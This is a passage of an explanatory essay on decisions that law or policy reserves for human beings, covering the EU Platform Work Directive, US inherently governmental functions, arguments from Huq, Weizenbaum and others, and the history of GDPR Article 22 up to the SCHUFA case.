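# Decisions reserved for humans: why some choices are kept from automated systems, and why those protections weaken under market pressure

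## What is a non-delegable human decision?

Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo manage their drivers and couriers largely through software, which hands out jobs, sets pay and tracks performance. The software can also close a worker's account, which amounts to dismissal for someone who works only through the app. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, lets companies leave most of these tasks to software. But under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being".

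Closing the account is therefore a reserved, or non-delegable, decision, which means that a rule requires a person to make it and forbids handing it to an automated system, however capable the system is. Such a rule, called a reservation, can be a statute, a professional duty, a contract term or a company's own policy. Canada's federal government has one for its own departments. It sorts automated systems by their likely impact and, at the two highest levels, requires a human to make the final decision (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses "non-delegable decisions" for the go/no-go decisions that companies building AI keep for human authorization, and notes that it remains unclear which ones they will keep.

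The words "however capable" distinguish these reservations from the many rules that keep a person involved because present software makes mistakes. Those rules lose their purpose as the software improves. A reservation still applies when the mistakes stop, even if legislators had them in mind when they wrote it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument for governments. Its "Non-Delegable Core" is based on who must answer for an exercise of public authority, not on the quality of the algorithm's output.

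### The parts of a reservation

Every rule that reserves a decision for humans needs to specify which decision it covers, who must make it, what that person must do, and what happens if someone breaks the rule. Drafters are often exact about one of these and vague about another, as in the platform directive.

Article 10(5) is fairly exact about which decisions a human must make: restricting, suspending, terminating and "any other decision of equivalent detriment". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, defines restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including access to assignments. Refusing to pay for a finished job is not on the list. The worker gets written reasons and can ask for a review, but software may refuse the payment first unless a court finds the harm equivalent.

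Article 10(5) specifies almost nothing about the person who closes an account. It requires "a human being", with no particular rank or qualification. The staff who oversee a platform's automated systems must have competence, training and authority, and the company may not punish them for overriding the software, but Article 10(5) does not repeat those conditions. American procurement law is stricter about who decides. It uses "non-delegable" in an older sense, unrelated to machines, to keep a decision from being passed to someone junior. When an agency wants to bundle several contracts into one because its mission depends on it, though the expected benefits are not substantial, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* lets only a Deputy Secretary or a comparable official approve it, "on a non-delegable basis".

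The directive requires a human being to "take" the decision but does not specify what that involves. Software may still collect the evidence, score the courier and recommend closing the account. A manager who then approves a hundred recommendations an hour without forming any judgment is rubber-stamping. Whether that satisfies a reservation depends on the test for meaningful human involvement, which is whether a person with the knowledge, information, time and authority to reach a different result took part before the decision was final.

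Data-protection authorities enforce the data-protection aspects of the article and can fine a company up to the highest maximum in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Workers have a right to redress, including compensation. If a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it cannot, pay for the damage. However, the directive does not declare a dismissal by software void, so the worker's account does not automatically reopen. Breaking a company's own policy may carry no penalty. For AI developers, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests a modest substitute for penalties, which is disclosing every instance in which an AI agent made a decision the company had reserved for people.

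### What a reservation is not

The platform directive also contains several rules that resemble a reservation. Asking what happens if no person acts helps distinguish them from a true reservation.

Platforms must monitor their automated systems, evaluate the effects on workers at least every two years, and employ enough people to do this properly. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, similarly defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. A monitored system's decision stands unless somebody intervenes, whereas a reserved decision takes effect only when a person makes it, so a courier keeps the account while the manager is on holiday.

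Designers of expert software have begun to draw this distinction too. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* starts from the finding that people watching a highly reliable system grow complacent and miss its errors. It proposes deciding in advance which stages of a job stay with people, and calls these stages "Non-Delegable Junctures". It names three in qualitative content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories. One is the repeated refinement of the codebook that defines the categories. The paper offers a design pattern, though, and its abstract reports no test of whether the pattern prevents more errors than monitoring does.

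Human review on request is weaker than a reservation, because the machine decides and a person looks at the case only if the affected person asks. The GDPR already gives people at least this much protection against solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about someone made without meaningful human involvement. Article 11 of the platform directive adds a two-week deadline for the company's reply. A courier who had only that right could lose two weeks' income before hearing anything, and one who never asked would get no human decision.

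Reports on the directive blur the two. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, relaying a European Commission statement, lists "access to human review of significant decisions". Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) says the directive "bans firing by algorithm", which is closer to Article 10(5).

A ban on a technology goes further than a reservation, which allows the tool but restricts who may decide with it. Article 7 forbids platforms from using automated systems, even with a manager's approval, to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether someone will exercise a right such as joining a union.

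Two older legal doctrines use similar terms. In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a party with a "non-delegable duty" may have someone else perform it but remains liable. An employer may hire an outside firm to make a workplace safe, for example, but is still answerable if the firm does the job badly. With a reserved decision, a person may not pass on the decision itself, even if they accept all the liability. The nondelegation doctrine of American constitutional law limits how much of its lawmaking power a legislature may hand to executive agencies. It can be relevant to automation, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) lists it, with due process and equal protection, among the doctrines that scholars have tested against agencies' use of AI. But it concerns the division of power between branches of government, and an agency staffed entirely by people can violate it.

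### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe human involvement in automated decisions in terms of a loop. A person in the loop takes an active part in making each decision. A person on the loop supervises the system and intervenes only when necessary. When people are out of the loop, the system runs without direct human intervention. A decision reserved for humans requires a person in the loop, because a supervisor who may or may not step in has not made the decision.

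A person in the loop can still have very little influence on the result. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to measure that influence using a concept from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their model, the person is the outside source. A question counts as "real" only if the answer can change the set of results the program may still reach, and the power to stop the program altogether does not count as such a change.

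Three arrangements follow from this. If the program has no real questions for the person, the input alone determines its output (mathematically, it is a total function), and the person can only let it finish or halt it. The paper calls this trivial monitoring and classifies it as "on the loop". If the program has exactly one real question and returns the answer as its result, the person acts at the endpoint, which corresponds to a many-one reduction in logic. If it can have many questions, with no limit set beforehand, the person and machine work the problem out together, which corresponds to a Turing reduction. In the paper's example, a route planner can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver from the start in deciding where and when to travel.

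Dismissal fits this scheme awkwardly. Chiodo and colleagues treat a halt as no output, but when a manager halts a dismissal, the courier keeps working, which is the result the courier cares about. A veto is therefore worth more in a yes-or-no decision than in route planning. It is still one-sided, because the manager sees only the couriers the software picked out and usually judges them on evidence the software selected.

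### A precedent: work that only officials may do

Governments had to choose which decisions to reserve for their own employees long before software could make them, because they buy so much work from private contractors. In the United States, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one "so intimately related to the public interest as to require performance by" federal employees. The government's main guidance, a policy letter of September 2011, kept that definition without broadening it, according to the law firm Wiley's *OFPP Issues Final Guidance on the Performance of Inherently Governmental Functions*. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) flatly prohibits using contracts for these functions.

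In its 2011 letter, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) gave agencies two tests for cases that no list settles. A function that meets either test must stay with officials. The first test covers work that by its nature exercises sovereign power, such as arresting a person or sentencing someone to prison, however little discretion it involves. The second covers work in which using discretion commits the government to one course of action where others were open, unless existing policy already limits the range of acceptable choices and officials oversee the result, with final approval where necessary.

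In federal hiring, for example, only a federal employee may interview candidates or select one, but a contractor may screen résumés under the agency's guidelines. Screening affects who gets an interview, which OFPP accepted because it does not equate giving advice or narrowing options with deciding. However, a contractor may not do work so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it pre-empts the official's decision. To prevent this, an agency needs enough trained staff of its own to judge the contractor's work independently. OFPP's letter concludes that when time pressure makes this impossible, officials may have to do the work themselves.

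The parallel with automated systems is close but incomplete. In 2011 the line was between two groups of people, and the ban applies to contracts, so it does not settle what an agency may do with software it runs itself. The written ban has lasted. The government began rewriting its whole procurement code in 2025, and the new text keeps the prohibition and both lists of examples almost word for word. In June 2026, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), the council in charge proposed moving the subject to the part of the code on service contracts, as its "logical home".

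### Three ways a reservation can weaken

A rule that reserves a decision for humans weakens when it is formally loosened, when it loses its effect in practice, or when people avoid it. Only formal loosening reliably leaves a public record, so a count of repeals and amendments will miss much of the weakening that happens in the other two ways.

Formal loosening means that lawmakers, or whoever else made the rule, repeal it, narrow it, delay it or add exceptions. The platform directive is an example of delay. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444. Article 10(5) is unchanged, but a directive binds governments first, and in most of the EU a courier cannot yet enforce it against a company through a national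 law implementing the directive. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken the directive, as it did with its corporate sustainability rules earlier in 2026. That is a guess about motives, though employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

Loss in practice occurs when the rule stands but the person it names no longer really decides. According to EDPS, police officers in Durham, England, kept the final say over whether suspects went into custody or rehabilitation, but after 2017 they frequently followed the risk score of an algorithm called HART. The likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Frequent agreement does not prove this, because careful officers with a good tool would often agree with it too. Establishing a loss in practice requires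 knowing what the officers did when the score was wrong.

Avoidance means moving the activity to a place, firm or legal form that the rule does not cover. For instance, a delivery app could hire couriers through a subcontractor and let the subcontractor's software close their accounts. The directive's drafters expected this. Article 3 requires governments to give workers hired through intermediaries the same protection, and the directive applies to platforms wherever they are headquartered. Article 10(5) covers the self-employed as well as employees, so relabelling the contract does not remove the protection. The rule is harder to apply when a courier's account stays open but the software offers less and less work. The recital's broad definition of restriction probably covers that too, but the courier would first have to show that a decision had been made.

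## Why keep a decision for people if a machine would decide it better?

In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at identifying defective water pipes. The people who replaced it found bad pipes far less often. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) cites the episode as one sign of public unease about machine decisions. No rule forced the city to switch, but a rule that reserves a decision for people also leads to more errors whenever the machine is more accurate. Those errors harm the people who get the wrong decision, so an argument for reserving a decision has to explain why the extra errors are worth accepting.

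### The case for the better decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tests four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the whole population, the affected person's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the complaint that machines neither give reasons nor treat people as individuals, and wider harms to society, especially through shifts in power. He finds that none supports a general right. He instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would have to respect due process, privacy and equality.

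The legal scholar Cary Coglianese supports Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. Coglianese argues that people should insist on better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them, and that the public's present preference for human decisions may fade. Coglianese and David Lehr had already argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American agencies can use machine learning within established legal doctrines.

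Even human review on request can add errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that most appeals come from wealthy parents whose children rightly received low grades. If human reviewers give in, the number of wrong grades rises. Huq would rather have reviewers examine how the grading tool performs overall.

Machines can be much more accurate than people. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* in October 2026. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures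 were 80% and 47%. A correct diagnosis doesn't settle which treatment a patient would be willing to go through, but a hospital would need a very good reason to reserve diagnosis itself for physicians.

One compromise is to let a person decide with the machine's advice, in the hope that the two together will do better than either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairing improved results when the person was the stronger partner and worsened them when the machine was. The experiments used much weaker systems than today's. If the pattern still holds, the compromise now reduces accuracy in more kinds of work, because machines are more often the stronger partner.

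Solove and Matsumi (2024) also think that people often review algorithmic output badly, but they don't conclude that machines should decide instead. Automated systems rely on what can be quantified and leave out the rest, which they think changes the decision itself. A program that closes couriers' accounts for late deliveries may apply its standard perfectly, while a manager might have been deciding whether a courier deserved to lose the work. If so, their error rates measure performance on different tasks. This objection is weaker where everyone agrees on what counts as the right answer, such as when checking whether a pipe is corroded.

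Huq agrees that some decisions should be reserved for people, namely those with no measurable outcome to predict and "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". He and those who defend reserving decisions therefore disagree mostly about how many decisions are of these kinds.

### Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that a great many decisions should be kept for people. In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right. But he objects, in a passage that Berry's *The Limits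 of Computation* quotes, that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. Just Tech's short guide to the book describes deciding as a computation that someone could eventually program, and choosing as a product of judgment, which can take account of emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. Moor's *Computers and Decisions* gives a reason to doubt that this distinction separates machines from people. A checkers program that picked its moves with a formula, and adjusted the formula as it played, improved until it beat a human champion. Its use of a formula does not rule out that it made decisions, since a human player could pick moves the same way.

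Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, condenses the book into two premises and a conclusion:

- It is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than "whole persons".
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe.
- It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

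Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, objects that people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, as when they vote. Similarly, *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) suggests that people may prefer fully automated lotteries because they want nobody weighing who deserves to win. Weizenbaum did allow for some detachment. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he wrote that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance from the patient while cutting but should hold on to a sense of the patient as a whole person, and that nothing should lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. He feared that therapy by computer would do that, but he offered no test of this prediction in the response.

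Weizenbaum set no upper limit on a computer's intelligence, but he held that its experience of the world would necessarily differ from a person's, so its intelligence would remain alien to some human concerns. John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answers that people who are both deaf and blind come to see the world much as others do, despite their very different experience. But those people still have human bodies and grow up among other people, which weakens the example. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg disliked much of Weizenbaum's book and found only this argument about experience persuasive. Lederberg (1976) holds that compassion and judgment depend on a lifetime of having been human. Language models now have only second-hand access to such lifetimes,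 through an enormous written record.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum also disagreed about the word "cure". Weizenbaum compared computer therapy to prefrontal lobotomy, which "cured" some disorders but did terrible harm. McCarthy replied that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it does not cure people. He thought work on a computer therapist premature, but asked what would be immoral about trying to build one with medicine's usual checks for efficacy and side effects. If a trial's measure of success can include every harm that worried Weizenbaum, the trial could in principle answer his objection. His argument supports permanently reserving therapy for people only if some harm remains when patients do well by every measure, and he never clearly identified such a harm.

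He may not have wanted a permanent ban in every case. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his remark that computers should not "now" be given tasks that demand wisdom, which leaves open the possibility of giving those tasks to a wiser machine later. Another of his objections would apply even to that machine. In 1972, he warned that no human was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", a phrase Berry also quotes, so nobody had a basis for challenging it.

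### Someone who can answer for the decision

Engin and colleagues base their Non-Delegable Core on that complaint about responsibility and set aside whether machines have compassion or wisdom. The core covers government decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgment that depends on context and can't be fully specified in advance. Their examples include bail, welfare eligibility and child protection referrals.

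Engin and colleagues start by distinguishing answerability from accountability. Engineers can make a system answerable by logging its outputs, opening its logic to inspection and auditing its results. Accountability requires someone who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule, and software cannot fill that role. They add that authority must run in an unbroken chain from the people governed to a human decision-maker. They conclude that a person must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", which rules out supervision from a distance and review afterwards.

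Engin and colleagues consider three objections, one of which is that people write the rules a system follows, so its decisions are already human. They reply that the core consists of decisions for which rules written in advance are inadequate, and that people who write a rule have not decided a case they never imagined. This is convincing for a child protection referral, but much less so for a law that suspends the licence of any driver above a fixed blood-alcohol level. The suspension is coercive, yet legislators specified it completely and can answer for it at the next election. The reply works better for moral judgment in context than for the other three criteria.

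Another objection is that a second AI system could check the first. Engin and colleagues reply that this lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person. That is true of the two systems alone, but a minister could be responsible for both. By the paper's own account, ministers traditionally bore personal responsibility for every decision made under their authority, though civil servants made nearly all of them. It is not obvious why the same arrangement could not cover software.

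The paper's best evidence on this is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. A statute that named one responsible official from the start might have prevented that confusion without requiring a person to review every case. But a reviewer, unlike a minister, would have known about the particular debt and could have refused to issue it. That advantage is real, but it would be lost if reviewers merely rubber-stamped the debts.

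Engin and colleagues regard the third objection as the strongest, and cite Coglianese and Lehr for it. A well-designed system can be more consistent than the bureaucracy it replaces, and easier to inspect and contest. Engin and colleagues accept this, but reply that such gains improve what the system does without settling who answers for it. The distinction is sound, but it does not establish how much accountability is worth. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may well prefer a decision that a court can overturn in a week to one made by an official who is responsible for it but never faces consequences. Engin and colleagues accept elsewhere that a state fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve results, but they do not explain how to weigh that failure against a loss of accountability.

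Its criteria also cover a wide range of decisions. Huq counts bail among the decisions that machines could feasibly make, because it involves a prediction from plentiful past data. Engin and colleagues place the same decision in the core. Both can be right if a bail decision has two parts: an estimate of the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend, and a judgment about how much risk justifies locking up someone whom no court has convicted. A legislature could let software make the estimate and reserve the judgment for a judge, but it would then have to make sure that the judge did more than repeat the software's score.

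Engin and colleagues extend the core to patterns of decisions as well as single ones. When software removes one post, it seldom threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of removals can narrow what a whole public gets to read. They require continuous monitoring of such patterns and the power to correct them. That may be sensible, but it is human oversight, so even their theory does not reserve every decision with serious public effects for people.

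### A judge who could stand in the dock

A convicted person might want a judge who is not only answerable but can also imagine being sentenced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that democratic equality requires people who judge others to be liable to judgment under the same rules. A verdict is then a form of self-rule, because citizens are applying to one another a law that binds them all. A machine has no liberty to lose and cannot stand trial, so its verdict comes from outside the community bound by that law.

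Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be prosecuted themselves. They argue that this possibility explains some core features of the jury and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim that juries began for this reason. They would accept robot judges once the legal system has robot defendants. Their argument doesn't depend on accuracy, and they intend it to hold even if machines become superior in every utilitarian sense.

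Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role reversal is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. If the point is to stop judges from being careless or cruel towards people whose fate they will never share, human judges may need the reminder that they could be judged themselves. A machine with no class or career of its own to protect might not need it, so a democracy could require role reversal only of human judges.

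Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) reply in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that one of those ends is mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A programmer could instruct a machine to shorten one sentence in twenty, or every sentence for a defendant with young children, but on their view that would be leniency by rule. Mercy requires someone who has the power to punish, understands what it would be like to suffer the punishment, and holds back. This answers Afrouzi only for readers who value mercy apart from the lighter sentence it produces. Another problem with the argument is that people find it easiest to imagine themselves in the place of someone like them, so judges may show more mercy to defendants who resemble them.

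Role reversal is also more limited in practice than in theory. A judge who is a citizen can face trial for theft but will never face deportation, and a well-paid official who rules on housing benefit is unlikely ever to claim it. The argument fits criminal trials much better than immigration or welfare cases, where governments have more decisions to automate. Even in a criminal case, it does not cover every role. Henderson (2019), in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, suggests that prosecutors may have to be human because hardly anyone can review their choice to drop a charge, while a machine could replace defence counsel entirely.

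### Insurance against a shared fault

Reserving a decision for people can also be justified on accuracy, even when a machine has the better record. Every copy of a program makes the same mistake in every office that runs it, while human case officers tend to make different ones. Nobody can be sure that a program with a good record has no such fault that would appear in circumstances it hasn't yet met. Keeping people in charge protects against that risk, though they make more errors in ordinary times.

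Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a fault of this sort. A machine-learning system rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had done better than other patients in the past. They did better because doctors had given them much better care. A hospital that relied on the system alone might have withheld that care, and so might any other hospital using the same system.

An example with invented numbers shows what the insurance is worth. In 10,000 decisions a machine errs in 2% and people err in 5%, which makes 200 errors against 500. Reserving the decisions costs 300 extra errors. Now suppose that the machine may have a hidden fault that would raise its error rate to 40%, or 4,000 errors, and let *p* be the probability that it does. The machine's expected number of errors is then:

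200(1 − *p*) + 4,000*p* = 200 + 3,800*p*

This exceeds 500 when *p* is greater than 300/3,800, or about 7.9%. Judged by error count alone, keeping the decision for people is worthwhile only if the fault is more likely than that.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that people decide independently of the machine and that nobody notices the fault until all 10,000 decisions are over. The table shows the effect of relaxing each assumption in turn, with the error counts when there is no fault kept at 200 and 500.

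| If the fault is present | Errors if the machine decides | Errors if people decide | The reservation pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide independently and nobody notices the fault | 4,000 | 500 | 7.9% |
| People partly follow the machine's faulty advice | 4,000 | 2,000 | 13.0% |
| Someone notices after 1,000 decisions and people take over | 850 | 500 | 46.2% |

In the last row, the machine makes 400 errors before it is switched off, and people make 450 in the remaining 9,000 decisions. Good monitoring can provide most of the protection of reserving the decision for people, with far fewer extra errors, as long as the fault is visible and enough people still know how to do the job. A fault that harms only a small group, such as patients with two particular illnesses, could stay hidden for much longer.

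Keeping people in charge as insurance against a machine's faults also stops making sense when the machine is accurate enough compared with them. The physicians in Microsoft's study missed 53% of the typical emergency cases and 64% of the very hard ones. Even if a fault had pushed the system's error rate to 40%, it would still have done better than they did on both. People's mistakes also aren't fully independent, since doctors who trained from the same textbooks will share some of them.

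An error count doesn't measure how much harm each error does. If errors made under the fault did twice as much harm as ordinary ones, the threshold in the first row would drop to 3.8%. The count also doesn't show whether the errors can be undone. A government that discovers a fault after a year can repay benefits it wrongly withheld, but it may be unable to bring back someone it deported into danger. Nor does the count reflect whether anyone is accountable for the errors. By this measure, 200 errors that no official made are simply better than 500 that officials made, which Engin and colleagues deny.

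The calculation also assumes that whoever runs the machine wants it to decide correctly. A government that wants to jail its critics normally needs many police officers, prosecutors and judges to go along, and any of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If software makes those decisions, the government needs only the few people who control the software. Engin and colleagues warn that mass data collection, opaque inference and fully automated decisions can together become a means of unaccountable power.

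The chance that officials will refuse an abusive order is no guarantee against abuse, since great numbers of them have carried out terrible orders. Huq also considered how machine decisions affect social power and did not find in those effects a sure basis for a right to a human decision. Refusal does make abuse slower and harder to hide, which matters most for arrests, detention and the use of force, and hardly at all for locating water pipes. The protection also depends on how many people decide and whether the government can easily replace them. If a law reserved every detention order for one loyal official, the public would have someone to hold responsible, but the law would do almost nothing to stop the abuse.

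## How have laws on automated decisions reserved some of them for people?

Europe's rules on automated decisions come from two sentences in the French data protection act of January 1978. One barred courts from basing a decision that involved judging someone's behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. The other barred public administrations and private bodies from basing such a decision solely on that processing. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the idea from this act through the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 to Article 22 of the GDPR. These EU laws extended the idea to every member country, but lawmakers added exceptions, and under most of them a person looks at the case only on request.

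### The French act of 1978

The act grew out of a public outcry over SAFARI, a plan to link the French government's files on each citizen using a single identification number. Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté* that in March 1974 *Le Monde* ran a headline associating the name with hunting the French. The government then appointed a commission, which worked in public.

The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had infringed anyone's freedom, and worried mainly about the future. Computers had a reputation for never making mistakes, and people who relied on their results would have every reason to invoke that reputation. The commission accepted that officials could use a computer to prepare a decision, as long as they exercised their own judgment before making it. It made an exception for decisions that had to be automatic, and it saw little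 danger in payroll systems, which apply precise rules that leave almost nothing to interpret. It also foresaw that, in practice, officials who could not analyze a complex model would have only their common sense with which to challenge it, so power would pass to the specialists who had built it.

The government's bill of 1976 would have stopped courts and administrations from using automated processing as the sole basis for a decision. Parliament extended the rule to private bodies and made it stricter for courts by dropping the word "sole". Djeffal reads this as banning even software that only helps a judge decide. On that reading, the rule not only reserved decisions for judges but also limited the software they could use. The ban covered only processing that profiled a person, so a judge could still have searched case law by computer.

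According to Djeffal, the senators who examined the bill were thinking of American "crime coefficients". They conceded that people made mistakes too, but feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Their argument was therefore closer to Engin and colleagues' case for accountability than to a claim that people make fewer errors. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

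### From a French ban to a European right

The European Commission's first draft of the 1995 directive, published in 1990, copied the French rule for administrations and private bodies almost word for word and left out the rule for courts. It also turned the ban into a right "not to be subject to" such a decision. The European Parliament and national governments then added exceptions. The final Article 15 allowed solely automated decisions in connection with a contract if the person got what they had asked for or had some way to defend their point of view. It also allowed such decisions where a law authorised them and protected the person's interests.

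In 1992 the Commission explained that a machine's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, a tendency known as automation bias. Yet Article 15 applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an official who read the machine's result and deferred to it could argue that the rule did not apply.

Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, found that authorities seldom enforced Article 15. The article also covered only processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or conduct. In 1998 France's highest criminal and civil court held that it did not apply to computer statistics used in a criminal case to compare physiotherapists' treatments and fees with their colleagues', because the comparison did not define anyone's personality. Twenty years later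 the Italian data protection authority took a broader view. It ruled that a car-sharing company had profiled its customers by setting personalised prices automatically, and fined the company €60,000. Italy's supreme court upheld the fine in 2021.

When the EU was replacing the directive, the Parliament also tried to address people's deference to machines. Its 2014 text would have prohibited basing profiling with significant effects "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and required a human assessment. Governments and the Commission did not accept this wording, and the GDPR kept only "solely".

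### The parts of Article 22

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies only when all of these conditions are met, and lawyers disagree about each one.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe a reading in which a decision settles something about a person, formally enough to be distinguished from the steps that prepare or support it. Under Article 22, the processing no longer has to evaluate the person's character or conduct, as it did under Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 22 can therefore cover a program that refuses a benefit to everyone above a fixed income limit, although Djeffal notes that some commentators would still require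 such an evaluation.

"Solely" means that no person took a meaningful part in the decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, holds that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee rubber-stamp the machine's results. Courts have often been more lenient, finding in several disputes that a limited human role was enough to take the decision outside the article.

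Losing a contract or a social benefit is a legal effect. A recital gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Scholars disagree about whether a favourable decision can count. If it can, a lender whose software approves loans automatically needs a legal ground for the approvals as well as the refusals.

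Even a decision that meets every condition may be left to software in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Where the automation is based on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A lender that can show that instant automated answers are necessary may therefore let software refuse applicants, and an employee has to review a refusal only if the applicant asks. Where a law authorises the automation, legislators choose the safeguards, and Article 22 does not expressly require them to include human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion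 or ethnic origin.

Article 22 therefore reserves a decision for people only when none of these exceptions applies. When one does, the article provides for human review on request or other safeguards that a legislature considers suitable. The United Kingdom has since replaced its version of the article, and the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals would reword the EU's version.

### A prohibition or a right to object?

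Because Article 22 of the GDPR uses the word "right", some lawyers argued that it takes effect only when someone invokes it. An employer could then let software reject every job applicant until one objected. If the article is instead a prohibition, the employer has to show that an exception applies before using the software.

EU countries had already split on this point under Article 15. Belgium wrote it into national law as a prohibition, while Sweden gave people a right to opt out. Djeffal points out that the choice affects how many organisations comply, because a company may be tempted to break a rule that applies only if its customers complain. Few customers are likely to object to the automation itself, since they cannot see how much of the work software did and usually contest an unwelcome result instead.

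Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, but its structure suggests a prohibition. If people had to object before the article applied, its exception for explicit consent would have almost no purpose, because someone who had consented would be unlikely to object to the same decision. The European Data Protection Board adopted the prohibition reading in 2018. The EU Court of Justice confirmed it in December 2023, describing the article as "a prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

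### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice gave that answer in its first judgment on Article 22, which concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some she believed to be wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and explained its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and the court hearing her appeal referred the case to the Court of Justice.

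It was unclear whether Article 22 applied, because a person seemed to have made the decision to refuse. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, software calculated the score, but a bank employee made the final decision. Companies had generally assumed that involving a person at the last step took the whole process outside Article 22.

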